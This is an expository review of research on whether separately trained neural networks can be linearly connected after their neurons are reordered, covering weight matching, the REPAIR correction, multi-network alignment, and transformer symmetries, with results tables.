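### Why a failed search cannot refute the conjecture

Finding a reordering that removes the barrier confirms the conjecture for that pair of networks, but a failed search does not refute it, because a suitable reordering may exist among the vast number the algorithm did not try. The search problem is NP-hard, and weight matching minimizes the distance between the weights, which need not minimize the barrier. The conjecture also does not specify how wide the networks must be, so a supporter can attribute any failure to insufficient width. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially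 impossible to disprove for any realistically wide model architecture".

Weight matching recovered the exact shuffle in tests where one existed, so its failure on ResNet-20 at standard width makes it unlikely that those networks were reordered copies of each other. A less obvious reordering might still connect them. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that networks of standard width still have similar training curves across seeds, so if no such reordering exists, something other than permutation symmetry must explain the similarity.

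### Averaged neurons lose variance

A barrier can also remain after a good match because averaging reduces how much each neuron's activation varies across inputs. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found that this variance shrank from layer to layer in averaged networks. By the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50, it had fallen to less than a tenth of its normal level. In a 35-layer fully connected network, it was close to zero, so different inputs produced nearly the same activations.

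The cause is that matched neurons are only moderately alike. Let X₁ and X₂ be the activations, before the nonlinearity, of two matched first-layer units with equal variance, and let ρ be their correlation. The unit halfway between them has variance

Var(½X₁ + ½X₂) = ½(1 + ρ) Var(X₁)

If the two units always responded identically, ρ would be 1 and their average would keep all of the variance. Jordan and colleagues found that ρ is typically about 0.4, so the average keeps 70 percent. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but if each of ten layers kept 70 percent of the variance it received, less than 3 percent would remain after the tenth.

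Their correction, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit of the averaged network without further training. It sets the unit's mean and standard deviation by interpolating between those of the two original networks, measured on about 5,000 training examples. The table shows the accuracy of networks halfway between two matched originals. Batch normalization and layer normalization both keep activations at a steady scale.

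| Network | Data | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, layer normalization | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

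The original ResNet-18 networks scored 95.5 percent on CIFAR-10, so the correction removed nearly all of that barrier at standard width. On ImageNet, a barrier of 20 percentage points remained for ResNet-50 and one of 13 points for the wider version.

The two rows for ResNet-20 help explain the success of *Git Re-Basin*. Residual networks normally use batch normalization, which in a finished network rescales each unit by fixed statistics recorded during training. Ainsworth and colleagues instead used layer normalization, which recalculates the scale for every input and so may stop the loss of variance from building up. Jordan and colleagues argue that this is why *Git Re-Basin* found a zero barrier, while an earlier study of standard residual networks found a barrier of 16 percentage points despite using a strong matching method. The ResNet-20 networks with layer normalization were about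 one percentage point less accurate at standard width.

The corrected path is not strictly linear. The correction changes the scale and offset of each unit, so the network at each point is no longer a weighted average of the two originals. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this but still count their results as support for the conjecture. In practice, the corrected path is much closer to a straight line than the curved paths of 2018 are, because REPAIR changes only two numbers per unit and calculates both with a formula.

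For networks with batch normalization after every convolution (the operation that applies the same weights at each position in an image), the departure from a straight line can be smaller still. Correcting only the convolutions in these networks amounts to remeasuring the normalization statistics for the averaged network. Gradient descent never trained those statistics, so the trained weights arguably still lie on a straight line. This correction brought ResNet-50 to 53.2 percent on ImageNet, and also correcting the outputs of the residual blocks brought it to 56.5. Ainsworth and colleagues remeasured the statistics in their ImageNet experiment too, so their 67 percent reduction also depends on allowing this step. A low barrier after correction is good evidence that two networks are compatible once their neurons are reordered and rescaled, but it does not meet the definition of linear mode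 connectivity.

### How alike matched networks are

The typical correlation of 0.4 suggests that reordering leaves large differences between networks even when it removes most of the barrier. Distances in weight space also suggest this. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) found that weight matching reduced the distance between separately trained networks by about 7 percent for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 20 percent for fully connected networks on simpler images. Yet the barriers after matching were small, at 0.17 in loss for ResNet-20 and slightly below zero for the fully connected networks.

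Closeness alone can't explain such low barriers. For ResNet-20, an estimate based on the slope and curvature of the loss around the two matched networks predicted a barrier of 7.5, about 45 times the actual barrier. This approximation, similar to the one Singh and colleagues used for branched copies, fails because the matched networks are too far apart.

Ito and colleagues explain the low barriers through the singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's weight matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in the layer's input and produces one pattern in its output, with a strength called its singular value. Reordering neurons can change the patterns but not the strengths. In ten networks trained from different seeds, the strengths in the hidden layers were already nearly identical. Weight matching mainly aligned the patterns of the strongest parts, which have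 the most influence on the layer's output. The weaker parts stayed misaligned and account for much of the remaining distance between the networks.

On this account, separately trained networks share their most influential structure and differ in much of the rest, but this conclusion depends on the matching method. Activation matching aligned the most influential parts. The straight-through method did not, even though it is designed to find low barriers. A reordering can therefore produce a low barrier between two networks without aligning much of their internal structure, and the barrier alone is not enough to determine which kind of match produced it.

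### A theory of width for two-layer networks

Experiments leave open why wider networks should be easier to connect. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, answer this for a simple case in which they can describe every perfect solution. A "teacher" network with M hidden units generates the labels by computing

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_M·x)

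where the weight vectors w₁ to w_M have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A "student" network of the same form, but with m hidden units, learns to reproduce f. When m is at least M, the student has zero loss only if each of its units is a scaled-down copy of one teacher unit (or is zero) and the copies of each teacher unit add up to the original. Two perfect students can therefore differ only in how many copies they make of each teacher unit, how they divide the weight among the copies, and the order of their units.

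Suppose the teacher has three units and the students have six. One student has three copies of the first teacher unit, two of the second and one of the third, while the other has one copy of the first, two of the second and three of the third. Reordering can match four of the six pairs, and these cause no barrier because averaging two copies of the same teacher unit gives another copy. The remaining two pairs each combine a copy of the first teacher unit with a copy of the third. Averaging their weights produces a unit that responds to a blend of the two directions, which is different from averaging their responses, so the loss rises.

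To find how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues assume that each student makes one copy of every teacher unit and assigns its m − M spare units at random. If X and Y are the numbers of spare units that two students assign to the same teacher unit, the expected share of units that find a partner is

1 − (M/2m) · E|X − Y|

where E|X − Y| is the average gap between X and Y. When m = M, there are no spare units, every unit finds a partner, and the barrier is zero. With a few spare units, the students begin to disagree about where to put them. For large teachers, the mismatch is worst when the student is twice as wide as the teacher, and the formula then leaves about a quarter of the units without a partner. In much wider students, the random counts even out, and each leftover unit also carries less weight.

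For large width m, the barrier after reordering shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/2), whatever the number of inputs. Halving this bound requires four times the width, compared with 2¹⁵⁷² times for the earlier theorem's bound on MNIST-sized inputs. The proof also makes the simplifying assumption that the matched units account for the same share of the weight for every teacher unit.

In simulations with six teacher units, the barrier after reordering peaked at 12 student units, as the theory predicts, and then fell. In other simulations, reordering cut the barrier by up to a factor of 100. Zhan and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on MNIST with layers between 15 and 100 units wide. The barrier again rose and then fell as width increased, and reordering helped little at a width of 25. These results agree with the theory only qualitatively, because real images have no teacher network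 whose units could be counted.

The assumption of random copying held when the learning rate was small, but high learning rates produced students in which some units were zero. Zero units cause no barrier when paired with each other, so these students were slightly easier to connect than the theory predicts. This is another sign that the barrier depends on how a network was trained as well as on its size.

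In this model, a barrier may survive reordering for two reasons. A student narrower than its teacher cannot reproduce every teacher unit, so two such students tend to learn different subsets. They then compute different functions, and no reordering can make those functions match. At twice the teacher's width, all perfect students compute the same function, but the barrier is highest there because they divide the computation differently among their neurons.

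## Whether one reordering serves many networks

Each pair of networks may need a different reordering to remove the barrier between them, so removing it for one pair does not show that a whole set of training runs ends in one basin. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, split the permutation conjecture into claims of different strength and argued that earlier experiments supported only the weakest.

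### Weak, strong and simultaneous connectivity

Let P[B] stand for network B with its neurons in the order P. The claims concern a set of trained networks:

- Weak form: for every pair A and B there is a reordering P, which may depend on both, such that A and P[B] are linearly connected.
- Strong form: every network A has one reordering P_A of its own, such that P_A[A] and P_B[B] are linearly connected for every pair.
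- Simultaneous weak form: for two sequences of networks, such as the checkpoints of two training runs, a single P connects A_t with P[B_t] at every step t.

Twenty networks make 190 pairs. The weak form allows an unrelated reordering for each pair, while the strong form allows only one per network, or 20 in total. The strong form implies the weak one, because undoing A's reordering, P_A, in both networks leaves the original A connected to a reordered B.

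The formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues is stronger than any of these. It requires a single reordering of a network to connect it to every other network, without reordering the others. The two networks A and B, which compute |x| with their units in opposite orders, satisfy the strong form but fail the formal conjecture, because the only orderings of A are A and B, and neither is connected to both. The formal conjecture would also imply that a path with one bend joins any two solutions without reordering either. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for it. They add that a figure in the 2021 paper depicts the strong form, but a theorem there establishes only the weak form.

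Later papers still differ in how they state the conjecture. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes it as a claim about pairs of solutions, while *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes it as the claim that all solutions lie in a single, roughly convex basin.

### Why three matched pairs may not share a basin

Suppose networks A, B and C each have two hidden units, and each unit's incoming weights are drawn as an arrow of length 1. The arrows point to 0° and 180° in A, 60° and 240° in B, and 120° and 300° in C. Averaging two arrows 60° apart gives an arrow of length 0.87, and averaging two arrows 120° apart gives one of length 0.5. Suppose the averaged network works with arrows of length 0.87 and fails with arrows of length 0.5.

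Each pair then has an order that works. A's 0° unit matches B's 60° unit, B's 60° unit matches C's 120° unit, and C's 120° unit matches A's 180° unit. But this chain of matches starts at A's 0° unit and ends at A's 180° unit. If B and C are both ordered to suit A, B's 60° unit lines up with C's 300° unit, which is 120° away. No choice of orders works for all three pairs, so the weak form holds for this set and the strong form fails.

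If runs shared one endpoint apart from the order of their neurons, each network could be relabeled once so that all of them lay in the same region. Only the strong form implies this. The weak form can hold for a set like the one above, in which any two of the three networks can be relabeled to share a basin but all three cannot.

Even the strong form covers only the straight lines between pairs of networks. The average of three networks lies inside the triangle they form, and the loss could be high there even if it stays low along all three edges. Averaging three or more networks is therefore a further test.

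### One reordering for whole training runs

For their main experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They found a reordering from two finished networks and applied it to earlier checkpoints of the same two runs. The reordering cut the barrier between the finished networks from about 70 percentage points of error to between 3 and 8, and the barrier was also in that range at every earlier stage of training. This is still above the two-point threshold that Frankle and colleagues used, and Sharma and colleagues call such networks "essentially" connected. A low barrier at the start of training means little, because untrained networks all perform at the level of guessing.

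Weight matching found no working reordering from the checkpoints themselves until about epoch 80 of 150, although the reordering from the end of training worked on checkpoints throughout training. This may be why Ainsworth and colleagues found no connectivity early in training. Yet a reordering computed at around epoch 10 gave about the same barrier between the finished networks as one computed at the end. Much of the correspondence between the two runs' neurons therefore seems to form early, and the layers nearest the input settle first.

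The same reordering also worked for networks it had not been fitted to. Sharma and colleagues branched copies from both runs and trained them separately. From about epoch 5, when copies of a single network become connected, the reordering found for the two parents also aligned their copies. The reordering therefore relates two basins, not just two points within them.

However, stability to training noise does not predict whether matching will succeed. With a peak learning rate of 0.001, copies trained from the same starting weights were connected, but neither weight matching nor activation matching connected networks trained from different starting weights. With a rate of 0.1 and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the copies were disconnected, yet activation matching connected networks trained from different starting weights. The branching and permutation experiments therefore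 measure different things.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in pruned networks. They pruned two separately trained networks in rounds, each time removing the smallest 20 percent of the remaining weights, resetting the others to their values from early in training, and retraining. They compared the two networks after each round. The reordering found for the full networks gave lower barriers between the pruned networks than a reordering found by matching the pruned networks directly. These results all support the simultaneous weak form. They extend the match between two runs across training time and pruning, but they don't test whether it also works for a third run.

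### Alignment through a third network

Sharma and colleagues looked for the strong form by training networks A, B and C independently, aligning A and B separately to C, and measuring the barrier between the reordered A and B. If one reordering per network were enough and the search had found it, the reordered A and B would be linearly connected to each other as well as to C.

For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it remained much higher than when the researchers aligned A and B directly. They conjecture that the strong form holds for sufficiently wide networks. The direct and indirect reorderings placed few neurons in the same positions, and they agreed no better in wider networks. Width therefore seems to make more reorderings acceptable, rather than helping the search find a single correct one.

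Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023), in *Mode Combinability*, had obtained a more favourable result with much wider networks. They aligned two ResNet-20 networks to a third, typically at 32 times the standard width, and found high accuracy along the whole line between the two. At 40 times the standard width, they also tested blends of all three, and the worst blend classified more than 91 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. These blends cover the inside of the triangle formed by the three networks as well as its edges, so the result is some of the best evidence for a shared basin.

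It is weaker evidence that the networks have the same neurons. When Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately mismatched neurons in one layer at a time, averaging still worked in four of the layers even with every neuron mismatched. The aligned networks also gave different labels to a substantial share of the test images. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that widening networks is enough to make linear connectivity much more likely. The strong form holds trivially where networks connect without any reordering, which may be another reason it is easy to satisfy at extreme width.

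### Going around a cycle

Researchers can check the strong form using three networks, A, B and C. If each network has one reordering that puts it into a common arrangement, the matches from A to B, B to C and C to A can all go through that arrangement. Applying the three matches in turn must then return every neuron of A to its original place.

In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) tried this with the weight matching from *Git Re-Basin*. The network that came back computed the same function as A but was in a different basin, about 41 units from A. The pairwise matches were therefore not the ones the strong form requires.

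This does not refute the strong form, because other reorderings might close the cycle. The search also gives different results from run to run. Crisostomi and colleagues matched one pair of networks nine times, changing only the random order in which the algorithm visited the layers, and the test accuracy of the averaged network ranged from 60 to 67 percent. A cycle can therefore fail to close because each search found a different acceptable reordering.

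Their method rules out such failures by giving each network one reordering into a shared arrangement. It chooses all the reorderings together to make the weights as similar as possible across all pairs. Because every cycle then closes by construction, the evidence is how well the average of the networks performs in the shared arrangement.

The results depend heavily on the network. An average of 20 fully connected networks scored above 98 percent on MNIST. For three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared at 16 times the standard width. But in the main comparison, an average of five ResNet-20 networks scored only 40 percent on the CIFAR-10 test set, or 69 percent after the REPAIR correction. An average of five VGG-16 networks scored 11 percent, or 62 percent after REPAIR. Single networks of both designs usually score above 90 percent.

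Crisostomi and colleagues also aligned five ResNet-20 networks, each four times the standard width, to one of the five. The accuracy of the averaged network varied widely with the choice of reference and fell as low as 65 percent. If the networks shared a basin after reordering and the search reliably found the right reorderings, the choice of reference should hardly matter.

Even pairwise merging gave inconsistent results for some public ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. In one trio, a merged well with b, and b with c, but a merged poorly with c. These networks came from different training recipes, so the result does not show whether repeated runs of one recipe share a basin. Crisostomi and colleagues still advise against assuming that suitable reorderings exist in general.

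Tests of more than two networks are still uncommon. *Model Merging* describes most permutation methods as "inherently pairwise". *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), which studies networks built from specialized subnetworks, trains three models per setting but plots the three pairs separately.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) developed a search for permutations that align several networks at once. They found that the loss around the averaged network became less sharply curved as they added networks, and concluded that joint connectivity was more likely to hold. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because their measure adds up the curvature in all directions, while a barrier depends on the curvature toward the particular networks being averaged.

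### Reusing a pruning mask

A pruning mask is a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Normally, a mask found by iterative pruning works well only with the starting weights it came from. Sharma and colleagues took masks from network A, reordered a separately trained network B to match A, and reset B's weights to their values from early in training. They then applied A's masks and retrained B. B reached the accuracy of the full network with as little as 6.8 percent of its weights. Without the reordering, B did not reach that accuracy with A's masks at any level of pruning.

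Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on more networks in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, this time reordering the mask to fit network B. The table shows test accuracy with 90 percent of the weights removed. The "original run" column is for network A retrained with its own mask, and the last two columns are for B. Training resumed from the weights at the epoch shown.

| Network | Data | Resumed from | Original run | Mask unchanged | Mask reordered |
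|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | epoch 0 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | epoch 25 | 91.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | epoch 25 | 96.2% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | epoch 25 | 90.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 25 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

Reordering the mask closed most of the gap for VGG-11 and the wide ResNet-20, a little under half for the standard ResNet-20, and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Reordering made almost no difference when training began from untrained weights. Adnan and colleagues suggest that the match was poorer on ImageNet because they used only a small part of the training data to find it.

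In one respect, this is better evidence of shared structure than a low barrier. A barrier can stay low even when many neurons are mismatched, whereas a reordered mask has to select connections that are useful in another network, and the unchanged mask serves as a direct control. But the gains are often small, because the unchanged mask already does fairly well and retraining can make up for a poor choice of connections. Researchers must also train B fully to find the reordering, so the procedure uses information about where B ends up. The result shows that two trained networks have partly corresponding connections, but it doesn't show that A's mask could have predicted B's.

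Networks that share a mask can still learn different functions. Adnan and colleagues trained five standard ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, each with its own reordering of one mask. Pairs of these networks disagreed on an average of 10.7 percent of test images, compared with 9.3 percent for networks pruned independently, each with its own mask, and 3.5 percent for networks retrained from the same early weights with the same mask.

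## Transformers and symmetries beyond reordering

Most of the alignment experiments so far used fully connected or convolutional networks, and the algorithms only reordered neurons. A transformer's weights can also be changed in many other ways without changing the function it computes. Two transformers could therefore compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them after the best reordering.

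### What a transformer layer contains

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small square patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. In every layer, several attention heads first add information from other tokens to this vector. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons then processes each token separately and adds its result. The vector that accumulates these additions is called the residual stream. A normalization step rescales the stream before the attention heads use it and again before the feed-forward network does.

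Each head has four weight matrices. If X holds the tokens' vectors, one per row, and d is the size of the head, the head computes

softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d) · XW_VW_O

Multiplying the queries XW_Q by the keys XW_K gives every pair of tokens a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The head uses these proportions to average the tokens' values, XW_V, and multiplies the result by W_O to get its output. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream.

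### Why reordering is not enough

W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and adjusting W_K to compensate leaves the head's function unchanged. Unlike a permutation, this change can be arbitrarily small or large.

Even the two-weight network w₂w₁x has a continuous symmetry. The weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give x, but their average, (5.05, 5.05), gives about 25.5x. The barrier grows without limit as the two weights become more unequal. Yet a curve of weights whose product is always 1 joins the two networks at zero loss. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) use continuous symmetries to write down low-loss curves explicitly and derive cases in which the straight-line barrier is unbounded.

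Rotating the residual stream also leaves the network's function unchanged, provided that every matrix that adds to the stream rotates its output in the same way and every matrix that takes input from the stream first reverses that rotation. Normalization does not interfere as long as it only divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, because rotation does not change that size.

No reordering can undo a general rotation. Suppose network A puts two numbers, a and b, into the stream, and a later layer takes them out unchanged. Network B puts in −a and −b, and its later layer reverses both signs. The two networks compute the same function, but the average of their weights puts in zeros. Swapping B's two positions before averaging helps only partly, because the output is then (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which keeps the difference but loses the sum. Reversing both signs in B makes it identical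 to A.

### Four classes of transformation

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort symmetries into four classes and match each class to parts of the transformer.

| Class | What it allows | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering units | Feed-forward neurons with a smooth activation such as GELU |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering units and splitting one into weighted parts | Attention heads; feed-forward neurons with ReLU |
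| Orthogonal | Rotating or reflecting a vector | The residual stream |
| Invertible | Any linear change that can be reversed | Queries with keys, and values with outputs, inside a head |

A ReLU unit can be split into two weaker units because ReLU(x) = ReLU(0.3x) + ReLU(0.7x). GELU is curved and lacks this property. An attention head can also be split, because its output is proportional to W_VW_O.

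Theus and colleagues fitted a simpler alignment than the table suggests. It reorders heads without splitting them. It needs no search over invertible matrices because it represents each head by the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which those matrices leave unchanged. Its main addition to earlier methods is a single rotation of the residual stream, shared by all layers.

Many transformers use layer normalization, which also subtracts the vector's mean and applies learned scales. For these, the researchers first moved the subtraction and the scales into neighbouring weight matrices. This conversion preserves the function but changes which networks lie on the straight line. Storing the two-weight network above as the product w₂w₁ gives both versions the value 1, so the barrier disappears without any search. An average of two heads in product form can also have up to twice the rank of either, which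 is too high for a head of the original size to store. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) say in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that for models with layer normalization the method yields only "a variant of LMC" (linear mode connectivity).

### Fitting the alignment

Theus and colleagues compared three ways to choose the transformation. For activation matching, they used an existing version for transformers. Weight matching pairs feed-forward neurons as in simpler networks, and it pairs heads whose two products differ least. For the rotation O, it minimizes

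‖R_A − R_BO‖²

where R_A and R_B collect the weights that touch the residual stream in each network. A singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A gives the exact answer. Since the best rotation depends on the pairing and the reverse, the algorithm alternates between them, and it settled after about five rounds.

The third method, learned matching, extends the learned method of *Git Re-Basin* to rotations. It starts from the result of weight matching and adjusts the transformation of B to lower the training loss of a mixture of A and the transformed B. The mixing proportion is chosen at random between 40 and 60 percent at each step. Learned matching took 5 passes through the data for the image models, compared with 150 for their training, and a quarter of a pass for the language models, compared with 5 for their training.

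The image models were Vision Transformers with six layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They had about 3 million weights each, and Theus and colleagues trained them from four random seeds on each dataset. The language models were two small versions of GPT-2 with six layers and 512 dimensions, trained on BookCorpus. The table gives the barrier in test loss, measured above the interpolation between the endpoints' losses.

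| Alignment | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching removed the barrier between the Vision Transformers. For GPT-2 it removed about 90 percent of the barrier, leaving 0.41 nats, which means that the averaged model gives the correct next token about a third less probability (as a geometric mean). The two language models are therefore much more compatible than they first appear, but the remaining barrier is too large to meet the definition of linear mode connectivity.

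### Shared structure or a flexible search

Applying an exact symmetry to network B can't improve it, because B still computes the same function. But each transformation of B produces a different average of A and B, and learned matching searches for an average with a low loss. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, about 1 percent as many as the network has weights. Learned matching therefore has far less freedom than the search for a path with one bend, which trains a complete new set of weights, but far more than a method that doesn't use the loss.

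Theus and colleagues ran several tests that help separate the two explanations. They measured the barriers on test data, so the alignment did not merely memorize training examples, but a flexible search could also find an average that works on new data. The barrier returned when they allowed only reordering in the residual stream, which shows that rotations matter. The comparison can't show why, because rotations both fit the architecture better and give the search more to adjust.

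The effect of the starting point is better evidence that the networks have something in common. When learned matching started from the weight-matching solution, it reached a zero barrier on CIFAR-10 within one or two passes through the data. Without that start, a barrier remained after 15 passes, so freedom to transform the weights and training on data were not enough by themselves, at least with this search. Weight matching alone removed between 64 and 79 percent of the barrier in the three settings without using any data. A procedure that compares only weights could hardly do this if the networks were unrelated.

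The learned solution also stayed fairly near its starting point. The pairings of heads and neurons hardly changed, and the further rotation mostly turned the stream by less than 45 degrees in any plane. Theus and colleagues call these adjustments minor, though 45 degrees is a generous limit when many planes can turn at once. The search also evidently fitted the alignment to the mixtures where it measured the loss. When it trained only on the midpoint, the loss was low there but significantly higher on either side. When it drew mixtures evenly from the whole line, a fairly high barrier remained around the middle.

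A more demanding control would apply learned matching to two networks that perform equally well but are known to work differently. If the barrier vanished there too, a zero barrier would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Another control would fit the alignment to one pair of runs and test it on earlier checkpoints or on branched copies, as Sharma and colleagues did for convolutional networks. A third would align two transformers separately to a common reference transformer, then measure the barrier between those two. Theus and colleagues report none of these controls, and they list the alignment of more than two transformers as future work. They cite an argument by Ito and colleagues that alignments trained on the loss may overfit its local shape and transfer to other networks less well than weight matching does, which gives some reason to expect a barrier in the third control.

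They also tried networks of different widths. A rotation can place a 256-dimensional stream inside a 512-dimensional one without changing the function, so they could align a Vision Transformer with one twice as wide. The loss rose notably near the smaller network, and only mixtures weighted toward the larger one avoided the rise. This is useful for merging, but it does not connect the two endpoints.

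Soft permutations relax the rules further by replacing each neuron with a weighted blend of neurons instead of matching it with one other. The weights are non-negative and form a table whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Blending can change the function a network computes. In the earlier network that computes |x|, for example, blending the two neurons equally would make the output zero for every input. Theus and colleagues found that soft permutations often improved the network at the midpoint, but that the transformed B generally no longer computed its original function. Training on mixtures from the whole line made B more faithful to the original but typically reduced the improvement at the midpoint. A low barrier after soft alignment is therefore evidence of a connection between A and a modified network, not evidence about where run B ended.

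### Position encoding and larger datasets

The available symmetries also depend on how a transformer represents the order of its tokens. The original design adds a position vector to each token's vector, which leaves the symmetries of attention as they were. Many recent language models, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between tokens m and n then becomes

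x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

where R_{m−n} is the rotation for the distance between them. An invertible matrix applied to W_Q must now pass through this rotation before its inverse can cancel it. Tran and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional settings of the weights, only matrices that rotate and rescale each pair of entries separately can do so. For a head of size 64, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers where there were 4,096. The single product W_QW_Kᵀ also no longer determines the scores, so the method of Theus and colleagues would need changes before it could handle these models.

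Tran and colleagues designed an alignment that respects the smaller set of symmetries and uses only the weights. It first pairs the heads, then aligns the matrices within each pair. They tested it on six-layer transformers for images and text in which only the first attention layer differed between copies. Pairing the heads left 62 to 91 percent of the barrier in loss, and also aligning the matrices reduced it to roughly 7 to 11 percent. Because the method never uses the loss, these results are cleaner evidence that reordering is too narrow a set of symmetries for attention.

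However, the copies in that test had much in common. The researchers took a trained model, reset one layer to random weights, and retrained that layer while freezing everything else. They then repeated this with larger parts of the model. Copies were reliably connected after a reset of the first attention layer, all attention layers, or, except on ImageNet, the first full transformer layer. When the researchers reset the entire model, the case closest to separate training runs, they found connectivity only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or three larger text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), despite trying many seeds and head orders.

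They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex for linear connectivity as datasets and models grow. Another possible explanation is that their procedure, as they describe it, aligns heads and feed-forward neurons but does not rotate the residual stream. That rotation made the decisive difference for Theus and colleagues. As with simpler networks, failing to find a suitable alignment does not prove that none exists, and Tran and colleagues add that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer.

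### Symmetries that depend on the data

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* examines changes that alter a network's function in general but hardly affect its outputs on the inputs it receives. Even a complete list of exact symmetries would omit these changes. Suppose one neuron is connected only to the first pixel of an image and another only to the second. If neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same brightness, either neuron can replace the other, even though the architecture does not make them interchangeable.

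To study this, the researchers replaced each weight matrix W with

F + D ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. F and D are fixed and identical in every run, and training changes only W. In one version, D removes a different random set of connections from each neuron and F is zero. This eliminates the exact permutation symmetry, so if that symmetry alone caused the barrier, separately trained networks should average well without alignment. They did not. The barrier stayed high for small networks on MNIST, and reordering lowered it about as much as it did for ordinary networks.

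Large fixed weights in F worked much better. They made particular features easier for particular neurons to represent, so the same neuron tended to take the same role in every run. Networks trained on MNIST could then be averaged without alignment, and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 could to some degree. In a test with 64 neurons on artificial data, the effect depended on how many independent directions the data varied in. Averaging two networks lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points with 2 directions, 15.7 with 8, and 6.1 with 32. With few directions, many neurons remained nearly interchangeable despite their fixed weights.

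Designers can therefore reduce one kind of path dependence, the assignment of roles to neurons, by building the assignment into the architecture. Connectivity obtained this way is partly a product of that design, so it is weaker evidence that ordinary runs converge by themselves. The researchers also proved that when the fixed weights dominate, a two-layer network stays close to a set of random features and cannot approximate some targets well.

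### Networks trained with AdamW and Muon

Two runs may also differ in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, a newer method, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that it acts about equally strongly in every direction. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether AdamW and Muon lead to different regions.

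The theory starts from the known constraints that weight decay λ places on each optimizer's solutions. If AdamW converges, no weight exceeds 1/λ in magnitude, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix to 1/λ. In sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, the zero-loss solutions that satisfy the AdamW constraint form a connected set, as do those that satisfy the Muon constraint. The two sets may overlap or be disjoint, depending on the data and the weight decay, but a zero-loss path still joins them.

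In a narrow network, the optimizer can fully determine the region where a run ends. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with only two ReLU units on a dataset whose inputs come in opposite pairs, v and −v, and whose targets are all 1. Each unit can respond to only one input in a pair, so the units must divide every pair between them. To change the division, a unit's response to some pair must pass through zero. The other unit can then cover only one of the two inputs, so the output for the remaining input is 0 and the loss is at least ½(1 − 0)² = ½. For suitable weight decay, AdamW's constraint permits one division and Muon's permits another. Every path between the two solutions, straight or curved, crosses this barrier, even if the units are reordered.

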